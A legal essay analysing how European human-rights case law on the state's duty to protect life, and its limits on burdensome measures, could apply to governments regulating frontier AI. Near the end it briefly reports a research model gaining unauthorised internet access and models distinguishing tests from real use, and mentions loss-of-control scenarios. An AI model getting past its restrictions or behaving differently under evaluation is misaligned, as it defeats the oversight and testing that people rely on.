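*Aydoğdu v. Turkey* (2016) concerned a systemic failure in which a premature baby died in a region where the hospitals' shortcomings were widely known. The Court observed that the government had not explained why fixing them would have been an impossible or disproportionate burden. So even when a public service is expensive, judges may demand such an explanation once officials know that a specific defect endangers patients.

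Detention is at the other extreme. A prisoner cannot choose a doctor or leave an overcrowded cell, because the state controls both. Munaretto notes that the Court has fixed a minimum living space for each detainee and requires states to provide it "regardless of financial or logistical difficulties". Cost still affects the quality of medical care above a minimum. The Court accepts that a prison hospital may not match the best civilian ones, but the authorities must provide prompt and accurate diagnosis and treatment, and account for a death in custody.

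### Feasibility and political choice

Munaretto, a legal scholar at the University of Göttingen, offers an explanation for this pattern. He compares the Strasbourg case law with that of the German and Italian constitutional courts. In the 1970s the German court heard complaints from rejected university applicants. It said that any right to a place was subject to the "proviso of the possible", meaning what an individual may reasonably claim from society. Under the proviso, the state does not have to do what is not feasible, and parliament decides which feasible things the state should pay for.

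According to Munaretto, the European Court of Human Rights has separate doctrines for feasibility and for political choices between competing needs. Under the *Osman* limit, which concerns feasibility, judges ask whether a particular authority could have acted differently, given what it knew and the resources it had. The wide margin of appreciation applies to political choices. This would explain why the Court examines a police force's conduct more closely than a health minister's list of approved devices. Unlike a finding that officers should have made an arrest, an order to buy robotic arms takes money from something else in the national budget.

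The analysis also explains why courts avoid full balancing, in which judges would weigh an applicant's right against everything else the money could buy. Munaretto imagines a state with ten legitimate needs that cost €1 each and a budget of €10. If the budget falls to €9, one need must go unmet, and a judge would have to make 45 comparisons, each need against every other, to choose it rationally. A school place and a hospital bed have no common unit of comparison, and most of the people who would lose out are not in the courtroom. Courts therefore keep to narrower questions, such as whether the state wasted resources it already had, discriminated between people in the same position, or fell below a minimum it owes everyone.

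This reading fits crime, welfare and detention well. In *Osman*, the judges considered only the steps open to the police at the time. In *Ribcheva*, the Bulgarian arrest case, they reviewed the planning but not the squad's equipment, which was a budget matter. In prison cases, they enforce a minimum standard.

Munaretto's distinction between the burden limit and the margin of appreciation is less clear in the disaster cases. In *Öneryıldız* the Court said that the burden limit "results from" the wide margin of appreciation, and in *Sentges* it cited *Osman* in support of the wider margin. The overlap is partly a matter of wording, because after invoking the margin in *Öneryıldız* the Court asked whether the city could have installed a gas-extraction system, which is a question about feasibility.

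*Budayeva* is harder to reconcile with Munaretto's account. He writes that when the Court holds a legislature responsible for failing to protect someone, it asks for better rules and organisation, not a reallocation of the budget. In *Budayeva*, the judges criticised the absence of any funds for repairs and concluded that "budgetary bodies" had not properly considered the requests. This was a review of a spending decision, though a light one. Russia might have done better if it had studied the requests and given reasons for refusing them.

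The cases also suggest that whether judges treat a measure as a feasible step or a political choice depends on how it is described. Turkey talked about slum policy, but the judges focused on a gas drainage system. Applicants therefore have good reason to name a small, specific step, while governments have good reason to present that step as inseparable from a much larger policy.

Munaretto's argument is about scarce public money, so it has limited use for AI. A rule that stops a company from running a dangerous process costs the treasury fairly little. Most of the loss falls on the company and on people who would have benefited from its products, and whether those losses count as a burden on "the authorities" at all is a separate question.

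### Where frontier AI fits

No court has decided how to classify frontier AI, so lawyers could plausibly describe it as a dangerous activity that the state should license, as a tool that criminals misuse, or as a matter of economic policy. The classification affects what a claimant has to prove and how much the burden limit protects the government.

| Classification | What the claimant must show | How much the burden limit protects the state |
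|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activity | Licensing, rules or supervision fell short of what the level of risk required | Moderately: the state may choose its measures but must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum |
| Crime by people who misuse models | Usually, that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk | Strongly, because offenders are unpredictable and suspects have rights; less if models resemble licensed weapons |
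| Economic policy | The government's choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation" | Very strongly: judges rarely look behind the government's priorities |

The argument for treating frontier AI as a dangerous activity starts with the Court's broad wording in *Öneryıldız*, which applied the duty to protect life to "any activity, whether public or not" in which life may be at stake. The Court also mentioned earlier cases on a fertiliser factory and nuclear tests. For a licensing authority, a large training run resembles an industrial plant because a known company plans it in advance and carries it out in data centres that officials can inspect or shut down.

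Turkey argued that the danger from the tip was not immediate enough to require preventive action. The Court replied that uncertainty about whether harm would occur was only one factor in deciding whether the state was responsible, and did not take the case outside Article 2. By the same reasoning, a government could not have an AI case dismissed at the outset merely because a catastrophe might never happen.

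The main objection to applying the strictest regulatory duties to frontier AI is that the Court reserves them for activities that are dangerous "by their very nature". In the Turkish rubbish tip case, chemists understood methane, regulations covered it, and experts had inspected the tip. Experts on AI disagree about whether the worst harms are possible, and most uses of a model endanger nobody. If every general-purpose technology that could contribute to a death counted as a dangerous activity, the category would include the internet and much of chemistry.

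A narrower classification would largely meet this objection. A court could treat as dangerous only models for which testing had produced specific evidence of danger, for example that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The test results would then serve as evidence of the danger, as the expert report did in Istanbul.

A government could also point out that public bodies ran the tip, the reservoir and the dam, while private companies build most frontier models. The Court criticised Turkey because its authorities had authorised the site, but a state that requires no licence for AI training could say that it has authorised nothing. This argument is weak because it would put a state that does not regulate in a better position than one that regulates badly. In *Kolyadenko* the lack of a clear legal framework was part of the breach.

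The argument for treating the danger as crime is that, in many of the scenarios people fear, a person uses a model to attack others. Nobody can predict which of a model's many users will do so, and the judges in *Osman* had this kind of unpredictability in mind. This classification would suit governments because the operational duty would seldom arise before the police had a suspect.

Claimants could reply by citing *Kolyadenko*, where the Court focused on the reservoir and the clogged river that made the rain dangerous. They would ask it to focus in the same way on the model that a terrorist used. The comparison is imperfect because a terrorist, unlike rain, is responsible for the harm. *Kotilainen* is closer, because the Court required strict safeguards for guns even though a criminal had fired the shots. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court also found a real risk to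 life from pollution that was often caused by organised criminals. A government would answer that guns, unlike language models, are made to kill. That is a fair point about most models, but a weaker one about a model that had shown dangerous capabilities in tests. In any case, the criminal classification does not cover unintended deaths, such as those caused by a system that its developer can no longer control.

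A government that wanted the most protection from judicial review would describe its approach to AI as economic policy. Slowing the industry down would affect medical research, defence, wages and tax revenue, and judges are badly placed to weigh these for a whole population. Munaretto's reasons for judicial restraint apply almost as well to AI as to budgets, even though the main burden is not public spending. But the welfare applicants asked the state to give them something, whereas a claimant in an AI case would ask it to restrain someone else's dangerous conduct, which is the ordinary purpose of the framework duty. Turkey tried to have the Court treat a dangerous site as a question of social policy. The judges agreed that social policy was for Turkey to decide, but still found a violation.

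The limit may apply differently to a state where nobody trains frontier models. Such a state could not stop the danger from a model released abroad at its source, so the threat would be more like the mudslides in Tyrnauz. *Budayeva* would then support giving the burden limit more weight, though the state would still have duties to monitor the threat, warn the public and prepare for emergencies.

For states that host developers, the dangerous-activity category best fits rules on reporting, testing and licensing, at least for models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities. The Court already expects such measures for industrial hazards. A demand to halt training fits the category less easily. The danger would be the same, but the costs would spread across the whole economy, and judges would be more inclined to see the decision as a political choice. The classification may therefore depend on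 the measure the claimant asks for as well as on the technology. A claimant who wants close review would do better to ask for a specific safeguard, comparable to a gas-extraction system, than for a halt to training, which is comparable to removing the entire site.

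## Whether the state was able to act

After classifying the danger, a lawyer has to ask whether the state could have done anything about it. A government that calls a burden "impossible" may be claiming that it had no physical control over the source of the danger, that its officials had no legal power to act, that it lacked the expertise or information, or that nothing it did alone would have made a difference. Each claim needs its own answer, and a government can make a weak one look stronger by combining it with others.

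### Physical control

The European Court of Human Rights considered a state's loss of control over part of its territory in *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004). When Moldova became independent in 1991, separatists in its eastern region of Transdniestria set up their own government with the help of Russian troops. In June 1992 they and Russian soldiers arrested four men, whom a separatist court convicted the following year. The men complained to the Court of ill-treatment and unlawful detention, blaming both Moldova and Russia.

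Moldova answered that it did not control the region, which nobody in the case disputed. The Court also accepted that Moldova could do little to regain the territory while Russia kept the separatists supplied and armed. But it held that the loss of control only narrowed Moldova's duty, and that Moldova still had to use the "diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures" in its power to secure the prisoners' rights.

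The judges restated the burden limit and added a test for governments that have done little or nothing. A court must ask whether the government could still have made a "minimum effort" and whether it should have. They said this question was especially necessary for absolute rights, such as the right to life.

Moldova met the standard for some years, but the Court held that it failed in its duty after May 2001, when the separatists freed Mr Ilaşcu. Before then, its Supreme Court had quashed the convictions in 1994, and the government had sent doctors to examine the prisoners, given their families money, and had a former justice minister negotiate for their release. The Court did not blame Moldova for dropping criminal investigations in Transdniestria, since they would have achieved nothing. But after Mr Ilaşcu's release, Moldova did little for the other three men except mention them orally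 in talks. No plan for settling the conflict dealt with their situation, and the Court knew of no approach to Russia on their behalf.

One partly dissenting opinion, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, was more critical of the state's conduct in the earlier years. It treated Mr Ilaşcu's release as a sign that at least some efforts to free the prisoners had a chance of success. The book chapter *Territorial Jurisdiction and Positive Obligations of an Occupied State* calls the majority's approach new, because international law had traditionally tied human rights duties to effective control of territory.

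Most states host no frontier developer, and *Ilaşcu* suggests that this does not excuse them from acting. A claim against one of them would in one way be easier to make than the claim against Moldova, because the people it must protect live on territory it controls and only the source of the danger is abroad. Such a state can prepare for emergencies, decide which models companies may sell to its residents, and press host governments to impose restrictions. A few of these states have more influence. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses the export of those machines.

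A government that only voiced concern at summits would be rather like Moldova after May 2001. The comparison is loose because Moldova knew who the three men were and exactly what to ask for. A state worried about frontier AI would first have to work out what it wanted the United States or China to do.

Residents of a non-host state would also have to direct their claim at their own government. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States* (2024), young people in Portugal sued 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions. According to *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change* (Abel, 2025), the Court refused to extend jurisdiction to such harm, partly because emissions come from "basic human activities" and the jurisdiction would have no limit. A claimant could reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models, which would answer the worry about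 limits, but would still be asking for an exception that the Court has so far declined to create. The Inter-American Court, by contrast, accepts jurisdiction over cross-border environmental harm causally linked to activity on the state's territory.

### Legal power

Under the *Osman* test, officials need only take measures "within the scope of their powers". If no statute allows an inspector to demand documents from an AI company or to stop a training run, the inspector does not breach the operational duty by failing to do so. But the treaty binds the whole state, including its legislature, and under the general law of treaties a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. The claimant can therefore rely on the framework duty instead and ask, as the Court did in *Kurt*, whether the law gave officials adequate tools.

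The Court accepted a complaint of this kind in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that their country's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) explains that the Grand Chamber held that the state's primary duty was to adopt a legislative and regulatory framework, and found a violation because the Swiss framework had "critical lacunae". It did so even though Swiss voters had rejected a stricter climate law in a 2021 referendum. The Court decided the case under Article 8 and found it unnecessary to examine the right to life separately.

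A state cannot excuse its inaction by saying it had no law in place if its legislature could have passed one. It can argue that it needed time to legislate, but that argument depends on whether it acted promptly after learning of the danger. Nor can a federal government excuse inaction by saying that its constitution leaves the subject to its states or provinces, because the Covenant expressly applies to all parts of federal states.

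Members of the European Union have a better argument that they were unable to act, because the EU's AI Act prevents them from imposing their own restrictions on the development of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states remain responsible for their Convention duties after they transfer powers to an international organisation, although it is more lenient where EU law leaves a government no discretion. A member state might therefore not be held responsible for failing to license developers itself, but it would find it harder to justify never having proposed such a rule at EU level, where it has a vote.

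### Developers' rights

In *Osman*, the requirement to respect other people's rights protected a suspect's liberty and private life, whereas an AI developer would rely mainly on the right to property. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", which includes companies. The Covenant contains no right to property, so an American developer would have to rely on the US Constitution.

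*Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), decided by the European Commission of Human Rights, shows how far a government may go in closing down businesses for safety reasons. The applicants were nine small businesses that cut meat from cattle heads for burgers and sausages. They had invested in special premises to obtain their licences, and nobody accused them of breaking the law. On 20 March 1996 a scientific committee advised the government about BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle that scientists feared people could catch from beef. Nine days later the government made it a crime to sell any part of a cow's head for food. Six of the nine businesses closed.

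The government paid for part of the businesses' unsold stock but refused to compensate them for the loss of their trade, although it gave much larger sums to farmers, slaughterhouses and renderers. The businesses accepted that the ban had a legitimate aim but complained that, without compensation, it placed an excessive burden on them.

The Commission rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It classified the ban as a control on the use of property, not a taking, because the owners still had their premises, vehicles and tools and could use or sell them. A control on use is easier to justify than a taking. The Commission would not treat future income as a possession until someone had earned it or had an enforceable claim to it. This made a large difference to the size of the loss, because an accountant had valued the first company at £1.3 million on its expected earnings, about ten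 times its net assets of £128,665. The Commission also noted that the Convention gives no automatic right to compensation for the effects of legislation. It weighed the owners' hardship against the aim of protecting the public from what the government called "a potentially fatal disease of unknown proportions".

The European Union's Court of Justice similarly found that a temporary ban on all exports of British beef was proportionate, given the great uncertainty about the risks, according to a summary on Lexploria.

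If judges followed *Pinnacle*, a ban on training models above a certain size would probably count as a control on use. The developer would keep its chips and data centres and could still run its existing models on them. Its investors would mostly lose expected profits from models that did not yet exist, and the Commission would not have counted those profits as possessions. An order to hand over or delete a finished model would be harder to defend, because it would take away something the company already owned.

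*Pinnacle* is a limited precedent. It was a majority decision of the former Commission about a tiny trade in cattle heads, so judges reviewing a moratorium on a major industry might be more cautious. The case also concerned whether a state may impose a ban, which does not establish a duty to impose one. Still, the decision makes it hard for a government to claim that property rights left it no lawful way to restrict a dangerous product, or that it could not legislate quickly.

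### Expertise and information

AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. A government might say that it had no staff who could judge whether a training run was dangerous and no access to the developer's test results. Even if both claims were true, the government could have caused the lack of staff and access itself.

Information is the simpler problem, because a legislature can require companies to disclose it. *KlimaSeniorinnen* helps claimants here, because the Court faulted Switzerland partly for never working out a national carbon budget, meaning the total amount it could still emit. By analogy, a state that hosts frontier developers but does not require them to report large training runs would have a weak defence if it said it did not know how many there were.

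Expertise takes longer to acquire, but a government does not need to have every expert on staff. Britain relied on an advisory committee of scientists during the BSE crisis, and the Turkish court that investigated the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız* appointed outside experts. A small country could pay independent evaluators or share the work with its neighbours. How much it should spend on expert advice is a question of cost, and what officials should conclude from that advice is a question of foreseeability.

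Developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after releasing it, so even a government that had asked for every test result might not know about those abilities beforehand. Ignorance is then a valid excuse, but only if the government asked, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the developer knew.

### Acting alone

The last claim is that the state could have acted but that doing so would have been pointless. Switzerland emits a tiny fraction of the world's greenhouse gases, and its defence in *KlimaSeniorinnen* implied that its own cuts would be a "drop in the ocean". The Grand Chamber rejected this argument, holding that each state has its own share of responsibility, whatever other states do. A claimant does not have to prove that state action would have prevented the harm, only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or mitigating the harm. Abel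 adds that the Court accepted a "more tenuous and indirect" causal link for climate change than in other contexts.

This reasoning applies well to AI measures that reduce danger whatever other countries do. If a state makes its developers protect their models from theft, criminals can steal fewer of them. If it requires tests before release, its own residents are safer from the models covered by that requirement. The reasoning is also easier to apply to the United States than to Switzerland, because so many leading developers are American that US restrictions would affect much of frontier AI.

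The climate reasoning applies poorly to a halt in AI training. Global warming depends on the total amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, so every tonne that Switzerland avoids helps a little, provided nobody else emits it instead. The danger from the most capable AI systems depends more on whether anyone builds them than on how many companies do. If one laboratory stops and a rival trains a similar model six months later, the halt has only delayed the danger by six months. That could amount to mitigation if governments used the time to prepare, but if the rival is less careful, the halt might make matters worse. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes a similar argument from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models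 that attackers were using.

Climate policy has a version of this problem. A country can cut its own emissions by importing goods, which moves the emissions to factories abroad. Abel notes that the Grand Chamber thought it difficult, if not impossible, to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without considering these "embedded emissions", yet left open how they affect a state's legal duties. The Court has therefore not fully answered the objection even for climate change. The same question would arise if a state banned training at home and then bought the same models from abroad.

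### Relocation and replacement

Opponents of national restrictions often say that AI development would move abroad. This can mean that a restricted company relocates or that a foreign rival takes its place, and a government has different means of dealing with each.

Relocation is difficult for a company that needs vast numbers of advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and several thousand specialists. A government can make it harder by controlling chip exports or by barring the company from selling models at home that it trained abroad. It could not as easily stop engineers from moving with the company, because Article 12 of the Covenant protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, with limited exceptions.

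The United States already tries to control computing power beyond its borders. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind". The US government adopted these controls as part of a contest with China, and some Chinese entities may get around them. Even so, Washington would struggle to argue that it has no means of stopping a restricted developer from setting up elsewhere. A smaller country with one promising laboratory and no control over chips could make that argument much more convincingly.

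The stronger objection for the United States is that rivals would replace any developer it restricted. China has capable developers, and they would not stop because American ones did. But on Bessent's own account of the chip gap, they would struggle to catch up quickly, so he cannot easily argue both that China is many years behind in chips and that any American pause would immediately give it the lead. The two claims do not flatly contradict each other, because China could narrow the gap with more efficient methods or rented hardware. A court would probably want evidence of how soon a rival could replace the restricted developer. Russia lost in *Budayeva* partly because it gave no reasons for its inaction, and an unsupported prediction that others would carry on is only slightly better than giving no reason.

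### The US–China talks of 2026

If neither country can reduce the danger alone, it matters whether they could do so together. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two governments would tell each other. China confirmed both steps in *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from its state news agency, Xinhua. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's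 preferred term.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump spoke of cooperation on super intelligence but also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on guardrails but does not specify them.

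Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he said that both presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. Xinhua's account does not mention this. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

None of these commitments limits the training of a model, so the talks are weak evidence that a joint moratorium is achievable. They are better evidence against a claim that joint action is impossible, because two rivals that can agree on an incident channel can at least discuss reporting rules or shared tests. The reasoning in *Ilaşcu* would require a state that cannot remove a danger alone to make a serious diplomatic effort. Trump's position would count against the United States, because a government that rejects international rules cannot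 convincingly claim that their absence left it unable to act.

Judges would still have fewer standards for assessing the state's conduct than they had in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Switzerland had joined the Paris Agreement, which set a common temperature goal, and the Court could compare Swiss policy with Switzerland's own commitments. The United States and China have not agreed on a common limit for frontier AI, so a court could ask whether either government had tried to negotiate one, but could not say what that government's share of the restraint should have been.

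## What the authorities could foresee

A state that had the means to act can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. The judges in *Osman* gave the unpredictability of human conduct as one reason for the burden limit, and governments often cite this reason after a violent crime that nobody expected.

### Why unpredictability limits the duty

To prevent every possible killing, a state would have to watch everyone who might commit one. That would take unlimited money and police and invade the privacy of millions of people who will never hurt anybody. Stoyanova (2020) adds that protective measures often restrict someone else's rights and sometimes override the wishes of the person they are meant to protect.

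Suppose that 100,000 people post violent fantasies online and ten of them will later attack someone. A screening method that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest, produces a list of nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Detaining everyone on the list would be indefensible, but suspending their gun licences for a month might be reasonable. How far unpredictability excuses a state's failure to act therefore depends partly on how much the action would have harmed the people wrongly flagged.

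### Prisoners on release

In November 1989 four people robbed a bank in Italy, and one of them then shot and killed a passer-by, A. Mastromatteo. The gunman was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences, and had failed to return from prison leave. Another of the robbers was a prisoner on day release. The judge who approved the gunman's leave had earlier given leave to the gunman's former accomplice, who had used it to escape.

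In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the victim's father argued that prisons, police and judges had failed to share information. Italy replied that any link between official shortcomings and the death was "objectively tenuous and subjectively unforeseeable". The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no breach of the duty to protect life.

Nobody could have known that this particular man needed protection, so the Court asked whether Italy had adequately protected the public at large from violent prisoners. It approved of the release system, which required a minimum time in prison, evidence of rehabilitation and a judge's assessment of the danger. Official statistics showed that very few prisoners on these schemes absconded or committed crimes. The reports on both men were favourable, and the accomplice's escape did not show that the two would plan a robbery together. The judges accepted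 that the victim would have lived if the men had stayed in prison, but held that Italy could be responsible only if the death resulted from a failure to deal reasonably with a risk that officials knew or should have known about.

Italy lost a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights, in which the warning signs were stronger. The judgment, *Maiorano e altri*, records that a prisoner named Izzo did not return from leave in August 1993. Police in France caught him three weeks later with false papers, a pistol and ten million lire. Italy later put him on day release, and he murdered two women.

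The European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note no. 148* (2012) summarises a closer case, *Choreftakis and Choreftaki v. Greece*. A man serving a life sentence won early release in January 2008 and stabbed the applicants' son to death that May. Greek law made release almost automatic after a minimum term, unless the prisoner's conduct in custody made it strictly necessary to keep him. It also deleted disciplinary penalties from prisoners' records after six months to two years, so the judges could not consider this man's penalties from before 2004, some of which were for serious incidents.

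The Court said it would have been preferable to let them do so, but it found no violation, by four votes to three. It gave Greece a wide margin of appreciation because European countries run conditional release in very different ways, and it wanted proof of a clear failure in the law because the causal link to the murder was weak. The Greek judges had at least seen a report describing the man's later conduct as "very good".

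*Choreftakis* is useful to a government whose own laws keep relevant facts from its officials. But the case was decided by one vote and concerned a system that still gave judges some information to assess. It would be less helpful to a state that had arranged to receive no information at all.

### Guns and ambulances

*Kotilainen*, the Finnish school shooting case, shows that a court may require little foresight when the precaution is simple. The police gave a student in Kauhajoki permission to buy a gun in August 2008. On 18 September a member of the public told them about his internet posts, which resembled those of an earlier school shooter. He had called school massacres "entertainment at its best". The victims' families argued, according to the judgment on lagen.nu, that several officers wanted to take the gun away but their superior decided against it after an interview of about ten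 minutes. On 23 September the student killed ten people.

Finland argued that the senior officer had no concrete reason to expect the posts to lead to anything more than fear and concern. It also cited a national inquiry, which had found that interviews by police or doctors were unreliable at detecting an intention to kill, because school killers could behave normally when they needed to. This finding supported Finland on whether anyone could have predicted the attack. But it arguably hurt the government's case on the gun, since officers who cannot rely on an interview have more reason to remove the weapon while they investigate.

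According to the headnote of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, the police had no duty to protect these victims personally, because what they knew did not point to a real and immediate risk to life, but they did breach their special duty of diligence over firearms. News Now Finland's *Human rights court rules against Finland in mass shooting case* quotes the judges as calling seizure a "reasonable precaution", which Finnish law allowed. Taking the gun would have imposed very little burden and left the student free. The reasons for caution in *Osman* hardly applied, since the police in that case would have had to detain a man or search his home.

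The Court had reasoned in much the same way in *Gorovenky and Bugara v. Ukraine* (2012), where an off-duty policeman with a history of drinking, indiscipline and violence shot two people in a quarrel. Nobody could have predicted the quarrel, but his superiors had issued him a gun without checking where he would keep it, and the Court unanimously found a violation.

*Kótai v. Hungary*, a judgment of 24 November 2026, concerns fear of unpredictable conduct in a medical emergency. An ambulance unit decided not to enter a Roma village without police protection to treat the applicant's husband, who has since died. The entry in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2*, a list of cases chosen for updating its guide, gives only these facts and does not mention the burden limit. Unlike in the release cases, the patient was a known person with an urgent need, and any uncertainty concerned the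 danger to the crew. On these facts, a state would find it hard to excuse a delay by saying that it could not have known whose life was at risk, though it might still argue about how many police officers it could send and how quickly.

### What officials "ought to have known"

Stoyanova argues in her 2020 article that whether officials knew of a danger is a normative judgment about how a state should behave, as well as a question of fact. A state has no mind, so judges infer its knowledge from documents and from what individual officials knew. When they say that the state ought to have known more, they compare it with a reasonably diligent state.

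She finds that the Court mixes several ways of making this comparison. Judges could ask whether the science of the time made the harm foreseeable, even if no official had read the studies. They could ask what officials would have learned if they had done their jobs properly, for example by commissioning research. Or they could look only at the information officials already had. The scientific test is the strictest on governments, and it is difficult to apply when the evidence was inconclusive. Looking only at the information officials already had is the most lenient test, but it may reward a state for failing to investigate.

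*Mastromatteo* comes close to the lenient approach, because the judges relied on what was in the prisoners' files. In other cases, judges have inferred knowledge from safety regulations, scientific reports, letters between agencies, or permits. In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey*, a child drowned in a pit of water on a building site. The government argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only recently begun. The Court answered that the authorities had issued a permit for the building and could therefore be assumed to know about it. Stoyanova adds that the state is expected to monitor an activity continuously if it is dangerous by nature.

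A government's own statements can also count against it. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta*, about workers exposed to asbestos, the government argued that anyone in such a workplace would have known the hazards, but also that it had been unaware of them for many years, although it was the employer. The Court pointed out the contradiction. A government that funds frontier AI because it expects the technology to become immensely powerful would face a similar problem if it later claimed not to have known that powerful models could be dangerous.

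The word "immediate" is almost as flexible as "ought to have known". In *Öneryıldız* the Court treated the danger from methane as immediate, although the rubbish tip exploded nearly two years after the experts' report. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal*, about the suicide of a voluntary psychiatric patient, the Grand Chamber considered only whether there had been warning signs in the days before his death. Stoyanova says that the Court has used immediacy to narrow states' duties in areas such as medical negligence, but has mentioned it in other cases without explaining why it matters. In a case about AI, the claimant would cite *Öneryıldız* and the government would cite *Fernandes de Oliveira*.

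### Counting the same burden twice

A government can rely on the burden limit to dispute both whether it should have found the danger and which measures were reasonable. Doubts about causation can also count at both stages, because it is harder to foresee a vague danger and to show that any particular measure would have prevented it.

A court can fairly consider costs at both stages, weighing the cost of investigating a danger when it decides what the state should have noticed, and the cost of removing the danger when it decides what the state should have done. The error is to let the cost of the remedy decide whether the state should have noticed the danger. Suppose judges think that halting AI training would be ruinously expensive. They could say that the danger was foreseeable but that the duty to protect life does not require a halt. If the expense instead leads them to call the danger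 too speculative to create any duty, they never consider cheaper measures such as testing or incident reports.

Stoyanova accepts that knowledge, causation and reasonableness affect one another, but argues that courts should assess them separately for clarity. The connection can also help claimants, because a state that understands a danger well can reasonably be asked to do more about it. Evidence that defeats a state's plea of ignorance therefore also weakens its later plea that the remedy was too burdensome.

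### Users, developers and models

Uncertainty about frontier AI comes from the people who use models, the companies that build them and the models themselves. The case law on human conduct does not apply equally to all three.

AI users are most like the criminals in *Osman* and *Mastromatteo*. If officials read everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous users, they would violate the privacy of almost everyone who uses AI. *Kotilainen* suggests that a state could less intrusively control access to the dangerous instrument. It might require developers to block help with biological weapons, or to check the identity of customers who want a model with those safeguards removed. Such rules do not require predicting what any one person will do, but a badly designed rule would also obstruct students and medical researchers.

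The low crime rate among released prisoners helped Italy in *Mastromatteo*. A similarly low rate would be less reassuring if a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. The Court has not said how to combine a very low probability with a very large number of deaths.

Developers' conduct is much easier to foresee, since they are few and plan their work in advance. They may hide results from officials or skip precautions to stay ahead of a rival, but a government can deal with much of this uncertainty by asking questions and checking the answers. Developers resemble the builder in *Cevrioğlu*, except that many states have never required a permit to train a model and so may have no file from which judges could infer what officials knew.

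The models are the hardest to fit into the case law. *Osman* refers to human conduct, and the natural-disaster cases refer to forces beyond human control. A model's behaviour is neither, because people build the system and choose its training but cannot reliably predict everything it will be able to do or how it will act in untested situations.

### Whether unpredictable models excuse the state

A government's lawyer could argue that the reasoning in *Osman* applies even more strongly to models than to people, because police officers have centuries of experience with jealousy and revenge and nobody has long experience of frontier AI. The rule against hindsight would prevent a court from blaming officials for missing a failure that the developer's own engineers had not imagined. Officials who do not know how a model might fail also cannot tell which precaution to take. In Istanbul, by contrast,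 the experts knew that decomposing waste gives off methane and that pipes can carry the gas away. If uncertainty alone created a duty, states would have to restrict every new technology until someone proved it safe, which comes close to the unlimited duty that the burden limit exists to prevent.

The claimant replies that foreseeing a type of accident does not require predicting the accident itself. No one in Istanbul knew which day the tip would explode, and the Vladivostok authorities could not have forecast a month's rain in one day. Both states lost because they had failed to control a known hazard. A company that tells officials it cannot fully predict its model's behaviour has given them information about the hazard. On this view, the unpredictability is part of the danger, like an unreliable valve at a chemical plant, and the state should require tests, containment and a way to shut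 the system down.

The claimant has the better argument about failures that have already occurred in some form, including in tests. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. After such an incident, a government can hardly call it unforeseeable that a model would get past its restrictions, even if nobody can predict which model will do it next or whether anyone will be hurt. The government has the better argument about dangers that rest mainly on theory, such as a system that permanently escapes human control and kills most people, because there is no agreed account of how they would happen, as there is for methane explosions.

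When a risk is uncertain, judges could also expect a state to investigate it before they would expect a prohibition. Tests and incident reports are useful because officials do not know what a model will do, so a state cannot easily cite that uncertainty as a reason not to require them.

### What states have been told

Governments have received a good deal of information about these dangers. Some thirty governments nominated members of the advisory panel for the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026. The report described how developers had added safeguards to several models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable.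 It recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is.

A government that nominated someone to that panel would struggle to deny knowing about the danger from biological weapons. But the panel's findings are general, so they would support a claim under the framework duty much better than one under the operational duty. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also warned about AI in September 2026. A statement from his office helps show that governments had notice, but it does not bind them, and the judges in the disaster cases relied mainly on technical warnings about a particular site.

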